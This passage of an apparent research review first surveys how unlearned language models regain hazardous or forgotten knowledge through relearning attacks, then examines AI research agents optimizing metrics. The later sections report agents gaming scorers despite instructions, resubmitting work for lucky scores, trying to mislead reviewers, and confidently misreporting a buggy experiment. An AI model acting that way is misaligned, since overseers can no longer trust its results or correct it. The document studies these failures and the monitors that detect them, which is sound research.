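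Xu and colleagues used the forget set itself for relearning in these experiments, so they may have retaught some of the material. In a further experiment, they used gradient ascent to lower accuracy on the forget set to zero, then compared relearning on different data. The table gives accuracy on the forget set in percent.

| Amount of relearning data, relative to the forget set | Forget set | Retain set | Unrelated text |
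|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 30% | 75.8 | 11.2 | 6.5 |
| 60% | 77.1 | 45.2 | 38.8 |
| 100% | 79.2 | 75.9 | 65.7 |

Training on unrelated text restored most of the lost accuracy, even though that text can't have taught the model the forgotten material. The model may have regained its general ability to process text rather than specific knowledge. The forget set consisted of scientific abstracts and computer code, much of which a model could probably predict without having seen it. Recovering an invented author's name is much clearer evidence that specific knowledge returned.

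The experiment also shows how little prompt-based tests can detect. Xu and colleagues tried paraphrases, a jailbreak, five solved examples from the forget set, and storing the weights at lower precision. None of these raised accuracy above 0.03 percent, but relearning on the forget set raised it to 78.2 percent.

Xu and colleagues found one case that came close to the ideal, using WAGLE, a method that changes only the most influential weights. Accuracy on the forget set fell to 37.8 percent and recovered only to 46.9 percent after relearning on part of the retain set. They call this forgetting "seemingly irreversible". The word "seemingly" is important because they did not allow relearning on the forget set in this case, and in their main experiments relearning on a tenth of that set had been enough to restore performance. Accuracy on the retain set also fell by almost ten points, which many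 developers would consider too much.

### Results for newer methods

Xu and colleagues also tested RMU and three more recent methods, UnDIAL, AltPO and PDU. At the moderate learning rate, unlearning lowered accuracy on the forget set to between 14.7 and 27.4 percent, and relearning raised it to between 72.1 and 79.1 percent.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the T and V test on Llama-3.1-8B. It tested RMU and also MLP Breaking, which trains the network so that its MLP updates on forget-set text point in a different direction from the original ones. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after retraining on T.

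| Facts | Original model | RMU: before / after | MLP Breaking: before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP computer security | 57.6 | 28.7 / 54.6 | 27.3 / 55.8 |
| WMDP biology | 64.0 | 26.7 / 49.8 | 29.9 / 58.8 |
| Years | 68.4 | 33.0 / 64.3 | 27.0 / 51.5 |

After retraining, the models had between 75 and 97 percent of the original accuracy. Two of the six results are below 88 percent, but the comparison with Deeb and Roger is approximate because Xiao and colleagues give the original model's accuracy without retraining it, and their unlearning often did more damage to other abilities. With RMU, the MMLU score fell from 65.1 percent to between 45.5 and 56.8 percent. Some variants built to resist relearning recovered far less accuracy. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports that the methods that looked best before relearning tended to recover the most after it.

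### Evidence that needs no retraining

Researchers can avoid the problem of reteaching by testing for surviving knowledge without further training. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) added facts to a model, unlearned them, and compared the result with the model from before it learned them. It tested many versions of the unlearned model on rewordings of the facts that had not appeared in training. Among versions produced by gradient ascent and similar methods, 77 to 87 percent retained the facts. Some had matched a retrained model on the original wording. Methods that edited the weights more directly made the model forget the rewordings too, but they damaged other knowledge.

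Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, used linear probes to look for traces of memorized text. They trained each probe to distinguish passages a model had memorized from paraphrases it had not, then tested the probe on a passage it had not seen. In a small network that had memorized one sentence, the probe remained perfectly accurate after each of five published unlearning methods. But such a trace may show only that the model once memorized a passage, not that anyone can still recover the words. When they removed the direction the probe relied on from another model's activations, that model could still recite the text, so the trace is at least partly separate from the memory.

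## Whether resistance to relearning is a trustworthy measure

After relearning tests exposed flaws in many unlearning methods, researchers began designing methods to pass them. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026), for example, proposes making the forgotten material as slow to relearn as possible. A model that has lost some knowledge should be slow to regain it. But a model can also be slow because unlearning has ruined it, because something makes it hard to train, or because the testers tried only a weak form of relearning.

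### Models too damaged to relearn

In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou applied the same relearning procedure to 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and measured how much accuracy each regained on WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. The RMU version regained 27 percentage points. Versions made with gradient ascent, gradient difference and a third method regained at most 1.2 points, which would make them look far more resistant than the RMU version. But these three models had also lost much of their general ability, and their perplexity on ordinary text (a measure of how badly a model predicts it) had risen roughly 100-fold to 1,000-fold. Three other versions regained nothing because unlearning had barely changed the model and had not removed the hazardous knowledge.

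TRIAGE distinguishes these cases by how sensitive the model's loss *L* is to each weight θᵢ:

sensitivity = average of (∂*L*/∂θᵢ)² over a set of texts

On ordinary text, unlearning shifted these sensitivities by 11 to 15 percent in the ruined models, but by no more than 2.2 percent in the models that recovered. General accuracy had also fallen sharply in the ruined models, so measuring it would have been a simpler way to find the same collapse. Resistance to relearning therefore means little unless it is reported with accuracy on unrelated tasks and accuracy on the forget set before relearning.

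### Models that are only slow to train

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) showed that a developer can make a model very hard to train without changing what it computes. Suppose a model multiplies its input by 2. It could instead multiply by 2,000 and then by 0.001. The output would be the same, but adding 0.001 to the second number would double the output, so training steps of the usual size would overshoot. When Rosati and colleagues did something similar in a few layers of a language model, its accuracy on WMDP and MMLU changed by less than a point, but ordinary fine-tuning made the model collapse.

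In principle, a model could resist relearning while still answering every question in the forget set. The protection is also limited, since Rosati and colleagues proved that someone who understands the method can restore normal training, though the resulting model is larger.

Models from ten earlier unlearning methods were also retrained at several learning rates. At the lowest rate, one model still scored close to random guessing after about 500 steps, but all the models recovered at higher rates.

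### More than one relearning recipe

The result also depends on the relearning data. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that a model can look robust after retraining on the retain set alone, yet reproduce most of the forgotten content when the retraining data also include the forget set. Retraining on the forget set teaches the model some of that content again, so the test that recovers the most isn't necessarily the most informative. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) avoids this problem by retraining on 10 or 30 percent of the forget set and testing on the rest. It tries three learning rates and reports the highest recovery. For a fair comparison, a model that never learned the facts should be retrained and tested in the same way, with the same three learning rates.

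Comparing unlearned models with one retrained from scratch without the forgotten data can also reveal too much resistance. *UNO* (2025), a study of image generators, briefly trained unlearned models on the class of handwritten digits they had been made to forget. All of them then produced fewer images of that class than a model retrained from scratch without it and given the same relearning. The retrained model had nothing to recover, so resistance beyond its level can't mean more complete removal. More likely, unlearning had made the models harder to train. The right target is the retrained model's resistance, which a method that maximizes resistance can overshoot.

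### OpenUnlearning's test of the metrics

In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) used relearning to test 12 metrics of forgetting, with a one-billion-parameter Llama model and 20 of TOFU's invented authors.

1. Train 30 models on the facts about these authors, worded in various ways, and 30 on similar material without those facts.
2. Measure the metric's faithfulness, the AUROC with which it tells the two groups apart.
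3. Take about 400 unlearned models. Discard those that lost more than 20 percent of their general performance and those that, by this metric, still know the facts.
4. Retrain the remaining models on the forget set, or store their weights at 4-bit precision (quantization), and compute the metric again.

If a higher score means more surviving knowledge, the two robustness measures are

relearning robustness = min(gain of a model that never saw the facts / gain of the unlearned model, 1)

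quantization robustness = min(score before / score after, 1)

ROUGE, which measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one in the same order, had a faithfulness of 0.79, so its scores for the two groups overlapped considerably. Its relearning robustness was 0.48, so models that had forgotten the facts according to ROUGE typically regained them about twice as fast as a model learning them for the first time. For example, if relearning raised the ROUGE score of a model that never saw the facts from 0.3 to 0.5, and that of an unlearned model from 0.3 to 0.7, the robustness would be 0.2/0.4, or 0.5. ROUGE's quantization robustness was 0.93, so lowering the models' precision rarely brought the answers back.

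| Metric | Faithfulness | Relearning | Quantization | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorization | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| Probability of reworded answer | 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.93 | 0.70 |

Extraction strength did best. It measures how little of the correct answer a model must be given before it can complete the rest word for word. Exact memorization, the share of the answer's tokens that the model predicts correctly, came second. TOFU's truth ratio was the most faithful but did poorly after relearning.

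The test assumes that fast relearning reveals surviving knowledge. Discarding models with poor general performance removes most of the broken ones, but a method that only slowed training would make every metric look more robust. The ranking may also not carry over to other models. *Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on models that process both images and text, and found that the most reliable of 13 metrics was BLEU, another measure of word overlap.

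### Patching activations into the original model

In *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) look for surviving knowledge inside the model. Their Unlearning Depth Score uses the original model, the unlearned model and a model retrained without the forget set.

1. Give the original model a question with its correct answer, and record the log-probability of the answer's key words.
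2. At one layer, replace its activations with those of the retrained model, and measure how far the log-probability drops. A large drop means that the original model's activations at this layer carry knowledge that the retrained model lacks.
3. Repeat with the unlearned model's activations.
4. Divide the second drop by the first, limit the result to between 0 and 1, and average over the layers that carry the knowledge, giving more weight to those with larger first drops.

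A score of 1 means the knowledge is as absent as in the retrained model, and 0 means it is intact. In one example, a model was meant to forget that an author wrote historical fiction and was trained to say it didn't know. At layer 13, the retrained model's activations lowered the log-probability by 1.30 and the unlearned model's by 0.30, a ratio of 0.23. The full score was 0.21. A method that reads each layer directly through the model's output layer gave a score of 0.80, apparently because unlearning had changed the form of the information without removing it.

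On an extended version of OpenUnlearning's test with 150 unlearned models, the new score ranked first of 20 metrics, at 0.951 overall. The direct readout scored 0.902 and extraction strength 0.875. Lee and colleagues also changed the robustness formulas to penalize unexpected drops as well as rises:

relearning robustness = 1 − |*u* − *r*| / (|*u*| + |*r*|)

Here *u* is the unlearned model's gain and *r* is the retrained model's. ROUGE's relearning robustness was only 0.20 in this test, down from 0.48. The new formula probably isn't the reason, because it gives higher scores than the old one when an unlearned model recovers faster than the retrained model. With the gains of 0.4 and 0.2 from the earlier example, it gives 0.67 instead of 0.5. The drop therefore probably comes largely from differences in the models or the retraining, which suggests that these robustness scores depend heavily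 on the setup.

Lee and colleagues tested their score only on TOFU. The score is capped at 1, so it doesn't show damage that goes beyond removal. Computing it normally requires a retrained model, although omitting the comparison with that model hardly changed the ranking of the 150 models.

### Restoring a class to a model retrained without it

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, patched in the other direction, from the original model into the unlearned one. They studied image classifiers that had to forget one class, such as birds. They used a sparse autoencoder to find the latents most specific to that class, then moved the unlearned model's latents toward the original model's values for the same picture:

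new value = unlearned value + 10 × (original value − unlearned value)

If the model recognized birds again after restoration, the researchers concluded that unlearning had only suppressed the class. Most of the 12 methods they tested failed by this standard, including retraining without any pictures of birds. Restoration raised the retrained model's accuracy on birds from 0 percent to between 95.7 and 99.6 percent, depending on the layer. On a second dataset, where the missing class was gas pumps, it raised accuracy from 0 to between 43 and 99 percent.

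Jang and colleagues attribute the retrained model's almost complete recovery to its pretraining on a huge collection of images, which had given it features useful for recognizing birds. The retrained model is the natural baseline for a model that the forgotten pictures don't influence, so a similar recovery after another method doesn't show that those pictures still have an influence. The test might still be useful to someone who wants to remove the whole concept of a bird, but retraining from a pretrained model is then the wrong standard for success.

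The procedure also adds some of the information it is meant to detect in the unlearned model. The restored values come from a model that recognizes birds, and the factor of 10 pushes them far beyond that model's own values. Lee and colleagues' score avoids this problem because it adds only the unlearned model's activations to the original model.

One method, EU-K, stayed at 0 percent after restoration, which Jang and colleagues call effective deletion. But EU-K resets and retrains only the network's last layers, so the earlier layers might still represent birds in a form that the retrained ones can't use.

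### JensUn

The best evidence for durable forgetting comes from methods that faced several kinds of recovery attempt. Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, introduced JensUn, which trains a model to answer "No idea" to forget-set questions while matching the original model's predictions on the retain set. For both goals, it minimizes the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two probability distributions:

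JSD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ KL(*P*, *M*) + ½ KL(*Q*, *M*), where *M* = (*P* + *Q*)/2

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. Unlike the forget loss in gradient difference, JSD has an upper limit. It also has a small gradient at the start of unlearning, so the first steps do less damage to the model's other abilities.

The main test used 100 questions about five little-known historical topics, such as the Cod Wars, that a three-billion-parameter Llama model had learned in pretraining. A fact counted as forgotten only if the model failed all 15 rewordings of the question, both when asked alone and when asked after some solved questions from the retain set. Accuracy fell from 76 to 0 percent after 200 steps of unlearning, and a judge model rated the general quality of the unlearned model's answers almost as highly as the original's.

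Relearning on the retain set brought a JensUn model's accuracy back to 23 percent. When the model had been unlearned for 400 steps, relearning brought accuracy back to only 3 percent, compared with 23 percent for RMU and 53 percent for gradient difference. Singh and colleagues also retrained a JensUn model on the forgotten questions for two topics and tested it on the other three. Its accuracy on those three was 5 percent after 200 steps and 15 percent after 1,000. Quantization didn't recover the facts.

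These results are much better than those of earlier methods, and the model answers well enough that general collapse is unlikely to explain them. But the large difference between 200 and 400 steps suggests that durability depends on the settings. Singh and colleagues did not test models above eight billion parameters, conversations with several turns, or languages other than English. Activation patching would be a useful further test, since Lee and colleagues found that another method of training models to say "I don't know" left most of the knowledge in place.

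### Changing the minor components

Xiao and colleagues traced the weakness of ordinary unlearning to the directions in which it changes a model's activations. Most changes lie along the few directions with the most variance, and relearning often reverses more than 90 percent of them. Their analysis predicts that after *T* relearning steps, the share of the change reversed along a direction with variance σ² is about

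1 − exp(−*c*σ²*T*)

where *c* is a constant. They therefore remove the high-variance directions from the activations before computing the unlearning loss, so that training acts mainly on the minor ones. They also combined this with CIR, an earlier technique that filters the gradients in a similar way. The table gives results on WMDP's computer security questions, in percent, with retraining and testing on different facts.

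| Method | Before relearning | After relearning | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 | 55.8 | 61.8 |
| With minor components | 26.0 | 52.0 | 60.4 |
| With CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 65.0 |
| With both | 25.9 | 31.6 | 64.7 |

The new method combined with CIR came close to chance and hardly affected MMLU, on which the original model scored 65.1. But the new method achieved little by itself, and most of the improvement came from CIR. Adding it to CIR also helped on two other sets of facts and with two other model families.

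Taken literally, the formula describes slower recovery rather than removal, since a direction with a tenth of the variance takes ten times as many steps to recover. Xiao and colleagues argue separately that relearning can't reliably reconstruct the minor directions even with unlimited training, because the gradients along them average out. Running relearning for much longer would test that argument. The researchers did not test jailbreaks or quantization.

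### Leaving the material out of the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to biological threats before training instead of using unlearning afterward. Their stricter filter discarded any document with at least two terms from a blocklist, which removed about 8 percent of the main training data. They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and found no loss in unrelated abilities.

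They also found that always choosing the longest answer gives 46 percent accuracy on WMDP's biology test. They therefore used a subset of questions that other models couldn't answer from the options alone, and a second version that scored each answer separately.

The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of related text, over ten times as much as models protected after training could resist. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't raise their scores either. Directly manipulating their activations raised their scores on the multiple-choice version of the test but not on the other version, so the models may only have become better at guessing.

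Even a filtered model's resistance to relearning depends on the fine-tuning settings. O'Brien and colleagues used one main learning rate. At a higher rate, Rosati and colleagues raised a filtered model's accuracy to about 62 percent on the original WMDP questions, though this took roughly two to six times as many steps as it did for most of the unlearned models they tested. Much of this must be new learning, since the filter had removed most of the relevant text. The filtered model therefore gives a rough baseline for how quickly a model learns the material with little prior knowledge of it. Most of the unlearned models recovered faster, which suggests that they had kept some knowledge, although they were built on a different base model, which weakens the comparison.

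The filtered models still did well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Adding a defense that disrupts activations on harmful text prevented this, but no combination of defenses withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with such passages. Filtering also requires developers to know before training what to leave out, so it can't handle deletion requests that arrive later.

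## AI research agents given a metric to improve

In March 2026, Chanin asked an AI research agent, Claude Opus 4.6, to improve sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on SynthSAEBench, the benchmark of artificial data with known features. The main score was F1, which measures how well latents detect those features, and the best earlier design had reached 0.88. The agent reached 0.95 overnight and 0.97 within another day, which matched ordinary supervised probes and was higher than Chanin had thought an SAE could score.

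### How the agent improved the autoencoder

Chanin wrote a file describing the task and told the agent to follow it repeatedly. In each round, the agent chose an idea, wrote the code, trained an SAE (about 20 minutes on one GPU) and wrote a report that it could read in later rounds. Chanin sometimes edited the file's list of ideas between rounds.

Several of the changes that helped came from Chanin's suggestions or existing code, such as starting training with more active latents and gradually reducing their number. The agent found two others by itself in published papers. The one that impressed Chanin most came from a 2010 paper on using a neural network to approximate a classical method for sparse coding. An ordinary SAE computes its latents in one step, and the agent's version adds a correction:

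*z*′ = *z* + 0.3 *W*ₑ(*x* − *x̂*)

Here *z* is the first estimate of the latents, *x* − *x̂* is the part of the activation vector that this estimate does not reconstruct, and *W*ₑ is the encoder's weights. If the first step missed a feature, that feature's direction remains in *x* − *x̂*, so the correction raises the matching latent. The SAE then keeps only the largest latents, as usual.

A single correction worked best. With more than three corrections, or with separate encoder weights for each one, explained variance rose but the latents tracked the true features less well. The same happened when the SAE learned the factor of 0.3 during training. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which also correct errors repeatedly, had shown the same pattern. An agent told to maximize explained variance would probably have kept these variants, and on a real language model it would have had no F1 score with which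 to detect the problem.

The average similarity between the latents' directions and the true features also rose, from 0.78 to 0.84. Chanin estimated that an SAE of this size could reach only about 0.87 even if its latents fired perfectly, so the agent had achieved about two thirds of the possible gain.

### Doubts about the result

Another researcher, using Claude agents, reached an F1 of 0.989 on the same benchmark with a different method. After training, the method checks each active latent and switches it off if doing so would not make the reconstruction worse. Its F1 is higher than the supervised probes', so 0.97 was not the highest achievable score.

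Chanin suspected that many of the high scores came from optimizing too closely for one artificial model, and planned to build a varied set of artificial models. Tests on real language models were inconclusive. With the factor of 0.3, the new encoder seemed to break, and with smaller factors Chanin could not distinguish its effect from the noise in SAEBench. Metrics often moved in different directions, such as TPP rising while SCR fell. Testing one change properly, with several seeds and levels of sparsity, could cost more than $1,000.

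The agent also made a mistake unrelated to the benchmark. In one round, a bug in its code kept the experiment from testing the idea, but the agent confidently reported that the idea didn't work. When Chanin told it to check whether the code was running, it found the bug and repeated the experiment, rescuing a good idea that might otherwise have been discarded.

An agent's reported result can mislead in four ways, and each needs a different check.

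- Overfitting is a real improvement on the data used for scoring that doesn't carry over to other data. Researchers can detect it by testing on new data.
- A chance gain comes from a lucky random seed or sample. It tends to disappear when researchers repeat the experiment with new seeds.
- Gaming the scorer means raising the score through a flaw in how it is computed, without doing the task. A large drop on separate tests is a warning sign, but someone usually has to inspect the agent's work to confirm it.
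- An honest error is a bug or a misreading of the evidence, and it can make an idea look worse as well as better. Running the same faulty code again won't reveal it, so someone has to check the experiment itself.

### Chance gains in a search over 2,500 probes

Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, to look for probes that better detect cyberattack requests to Gemini. In AlphaEvolve, a language model repeatedly rewrites a program, and the versions that score best become examples for the next round. The search started from an attention probe and tried about 2,500 designs. By its own metric, it closed about half the gap in test error between the attention probe and a perfect one.

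The error fell sharply early in the search. Kramár and colleagues attribute this largely to "climbing randomness", meaning that the search selected random seeds that happened to produce probes that did well on the metric. To reduce this effect, they trained each design from several seeds before scoring it.

They then retrained the final design on their full training data and compared it with other probes on the test data. The table includes the selected probe, which people designed. All figures are percentages.

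| Measure | Attention probe | AlphaEvolve's probe | Selected probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long attacks missed | 87.9 | 4.8 | 3.0 |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.4 | 11.3 | 2.4 |
| Ordinary long requests flagged | 0.0 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Weighted error | 3.5 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Weighted error, missed attacks counted less | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.88 |

The weighted error fell by 28 percent, a smaller improvement than on the search's own metric. The gain was still unlikely to be luck, because AlphaEvolve's probe beat the attention probe more than 96 percent of the time when Kramár and colleagues repeatedly resampled their training runs. It was about as good as the selected probe. But almost all of the improvement came from long attacks, and it depended on how heavily the metric counted missed attacks. In the last row, where missed attacks count a fifth as much, AlphaEvolve's probe was no better than the one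 the search started from.

Overfitting may also have contributed, because the search's metric included some long prompts of the kind later used for testing. To check for this, Kramár and colleagues tried the design on a different model and unrelated classification tasks, where it did as well as the attention probe. Those tasks didn't involve very long prompts, so this result can't show whether the gain on long attacks was inflated. The selected probe is better evidence that the gain was real, because it also relies on the highest-scoring part of a prompt and handled long attacks just as well.

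### Gaming the scorer

In a separate search, Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to look for prompts to test Gemini's defenses. Some early runs raised the score through a flaw in the metric. The researchers fixed the flaw but report that such surprises were common. They advise starting with small runs and tracking measures that the search doesn't optimize.

Gaming was easier to measure in *AGENTIC-IMODELS* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, 2026), which had two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, invent statistical models for tables of data. The agents tried to improve both accuracy on 65 datasets and an interpretability score that resembles the explanation scores for latents. GPT-4o reads only the printed description of a fitted model and answers questions about it, such as what it predicts for a certain input. The score is the share of these tests passed. The agents worked with 43 tests,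 and the researchers held back another 157.

Some of the agents' models did well on the 43 tests but much worse on the 157. When Singh and colleagues inspected these models, they found that many were gaming the tests, although the agents had been told not to. The problem was most prominent with Codex at its highest reasoning setting. The researchers excluded models with a large gap between the two scores. Among the remaining 228, the two scores had a correlation of 0.65, which is somewhat inflated because excluding such models tends to raise the correlation. A researcher with only the 43 tests could not have identified the excluded models by their scores.

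Many of the models were still real improvements. One was nearly as accurate as TabPFN, the most accurate existing model in the comparison, and passed 71 percent of the held-out tests, while TabPFN passed 17 percent. The models from one run also did well on 16 new datasets. Singh and colleagues then gave ten of the best models to four AI systems for data analysis and compared the systems' work with analyses by experts. Average ratings rose by 8 to 73 percent. Pointing the systems to existing packages instead changed ratings by less than 4 percent in the cases they report. GPT-4o both answered the interpretability questions and rated the analyses, so its preferences may have influenced both results. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their metric is an imperfect proxy.

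Held-out tests can suggest that an agent gamed a score, but finding the responsible step means reading a long record of its work. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can find that step. Their benchmark, HackBench, has 169 records of agents working on machine learning research. In 41, the agent gamed its task unprompted. In the other 128, the researchers had a language model insert the gaming into a real record. The median record has 264 commands, only one of which is part of the gaming.

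The best monitor, Claude Opus 5, found an average of 73 percent of the offending commands in a record, and 70 percent of its flags were correct. Its average F1 was 65 percent, while six of the eight models tested scored below 53 percent. These rates measure how well monitors locate gaming, not how often agents game tasks. Li and colleagues had to insert most of their examples, partly because agents in preliminary experiments rarely gamed a task when the instructions explicitly prohibited it. The results also don't show how often a monitor would accuse an honest agent, because every record in HackBench contains gaming.

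### Honest errors in interpretability experiments

SAEScientist-Bench makes honest errors easier to study because agents don't see the final score while they work. Given a concept, they write test sentences, see which latents fire, and submit one latent. The overall score averages the scores for separation, steering, and how strongly the latent fires compared with the dictionary's other latents. The best agent, Kimi K3, scored 65.8, compared with 85.6 for latents chosen by experts.

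Tan and colleagues found that agents often designed good experiments but misread the results. To find a latent for Portuguese, Claude Opus 5 wrote matching sentences in Portuguese, Spanish and English. It then submitted a latent that fired more strongly on the English sentence (4.50) than on the Portuguese one (3.81). On another task, GLM-5.2 was looking for a latent for descriptions of clinical symptoms. It tested its candidate on a patient history without symptoms, got a strong activation of 70.25, and dismissed it as negligible.

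Agents also used such tests well. When Claude Opus 5 was looking for a latent for cats, one candidate fired at 32.92 on sentences about cats. To check whether it was responding to the letters "cat", the agent tried unrelated phrases containing them. The latent fired at 44.00 on "Copycat killer" and 24.54 on "Catalytic converter", so the agent rejected it and instead chose the same latent as the experts.

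Some of the gap between agents and experts comes from how the benchmark defines success. For Portuguese, GPT-5.6 Sol found a latent that separated the texts perfectly and steered the model slightly better than the experts' latent (88.8 against 85.0). But the agent's latent scored 64.2 overall, against 95.0 for the experts', because it fired weakly compared with other latents. Someone who only wanted the model to write in Portuguese would have little reason to prefer the experts' latent.

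### Agents that reduced alignment failures

The best evidence that agents can make real progress on a metric comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They studied ten kinds of misbehavior that existing benchmarks already measure, including deception, compliance with jailbreaks, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). For each one, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed ways to train a small open model, ran each for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and received a score on three to five benchmarks:

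share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

For each benchmark, the agents' metric measured the share of the gap to 1.0 that they closed. Raising a score from 0.6 to 0.8, for example, closes half of the gap. The agents optimized the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any one benchmark fails to improve. This made it harder to succeed by concentrating on the easiest benchmark.

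Chen and colleagues built in several safeguards.

- The agents never saw the test questions, and the operating system blocked their access to the held-out data.
- A separate program scored each trained model and rejected it if it had become clearly worse at math, general knowledge or following instructions.
- Before training, the agent described its method in a short paper that it could not change after seeing the results.
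- A monitor read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model.

For all ten problems, the top method beat the original model on a held-out benchmark that the agents never knew about. The gains held up when the researchers tested selected methods on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The trained models also did better in almost every comparison using Petri, a tool designed to provoke misbehavior in conversations. Overfitting to the original questions is therefore unlikely to explain the gains. The variety of benchmarks was important, since methods that agents developed using only one didn't generalize.

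The comparison with people is harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues asked 28 researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, to propose methods for seven of the problems. Each had up to eight hours, and together they submitted 30 ideas. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, taking an average of 6.4 hours. But people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, and luck would tend to raise the best of that many. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's other abilities, so the agents had little to beat. Chen and colleagues see the result as evidence that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine, not as a direct comparison.

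A fairer test of human guidance compared 30 runs that started from one of the human ideas with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups performed similarly. That suggests the agents didn't need a person's idea to get started on these problems, though people had chosen the benchmarks.

After the runs, a monitor flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. Ten involved training data made to resemble a benchmark, and eight involved attempts to mislead the reviewer, with some attempts in more than one category. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked. The true rate may be higher, because the monitor could have missed some cases. Claude Opus 4.8, which confirmed the cheating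 here, found only 55 percent of the offending commands on HackBench. But locating exact commands is harder than recognizing a suspicious attempt, so that figure doesn't directly show what share of cheating attempts was caught here.

In an early test on a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. Training on about 2,400 examples raised the model's Petri score to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the released version. The agent was optimizing the Petri score this time, so the result is weaker evidence of general improvement than the earlier tests.

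Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to problems that benchmarks or automated audits can already measure. They didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks, and their checks for lost abilities covered only three areas. They also note that researchers at leading AI companies might have produced stronger ideas with more time and resources.

The agents in that study depended on people to choose good benchmarks, and agents are still much worse at making their own. When Li and colleagues asked an agent to create a difficult AI research benchmark without human direction, Claude Opus 5 scored 98 percent on it. With detailed human instructions and selected source material, agents produced harder benchmarks, on which Claude Opus 5 scored 65.9 and 84.4 percent. The comparison includes only one run without direction. Difficulty alone is also a poor target,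 since broken tasks can make a benchmark hard. In one run, the version with the lowest score so far failed a check on whether its tasks were feasible, and the agent had to continue from an earlier version.

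## The argument that automation would multiply false progress

Human researchers took years to discover how much probe accuracy, reconstruction error and forget accuracy overstated how well interpretability and unlearning methods worked. AI research agents work much faster. Chen and colleagues' agents made roughly 150 scored attempts on each alignment failure within two days. The argument is that if human research produces some false progress, automated research might produce more of it than anyone can correct.

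1. People direct agents at goals that a program can score.
2. The scores leave out part of what people want.
3. The more candidates a search tries, the more it finds that score well without being good.
4. Many results share the resulting errors, and reviewers find them hard to notice.
5. Therefore, apparent progress grows faster than real progress.

### Agents work on what a program can score

An agent that works unattended needs some way to tell whether an idea helped, and a score is the easiest to provide. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, chose a problem whose outcome they could grade automatically. The task was to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. The score was

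performance gap recovered = (trained model − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model)

where each term is a model's performance on test data. Nine agents reached 0.97 in five days, while two of the researchers reached 0.23 after spending seven days tuning earlier methods.

Agents seem to do much worse without a score. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks, and note that most evaluations of whether AI can automate AI research use verifiable tasks. Their evidence comes from Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, who gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers, six days and $3,000 of model use. The papers' original authors graded the agents' work 2 and 1 out of 6, both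 clear rejections. The agents handled all the engineering, but tested their hypotheses on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading. The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8, and newer models are available. But if the difference is real, people have a reason to turn open questions into scores before giving them to agents.

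People tend to direct agents at what a program can score, but they do not have to. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of agents a topic or a whole field and told them to make "real, correct, useful progress". Within weeks, the agents had produced notes, paper drafts and proofs in five areas of optimization theory and physical science. The researchers found no major scientific error in the part they had checked. The work is only a partial exception, because some of the best-supported results are proofs that a computer verified.

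### How much the scores leave out

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can safely put an advanced AI system where it could do serious harm to see whether it does. Researchers instead use proxies such as honesty tests and probes, then judge how much the results reveal about the system's behavior after release. That judgment has no clear standard of success, and people may get it wrong in systematic ways.

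Even a carefully built score can leave out something important. Wen and colleagues tried one of their agents' best ideas when training a commercial Claude model, but the score rose by only half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they adapted the idea poorly, but they also found that agents were good at discovering tricks specific to one dataset. On math problems, for example, an agent noticed that the most common answer was often correct, so it could label answers without using the weak model. Such tricks even passed tests on harder problems meant to differ from the training data.

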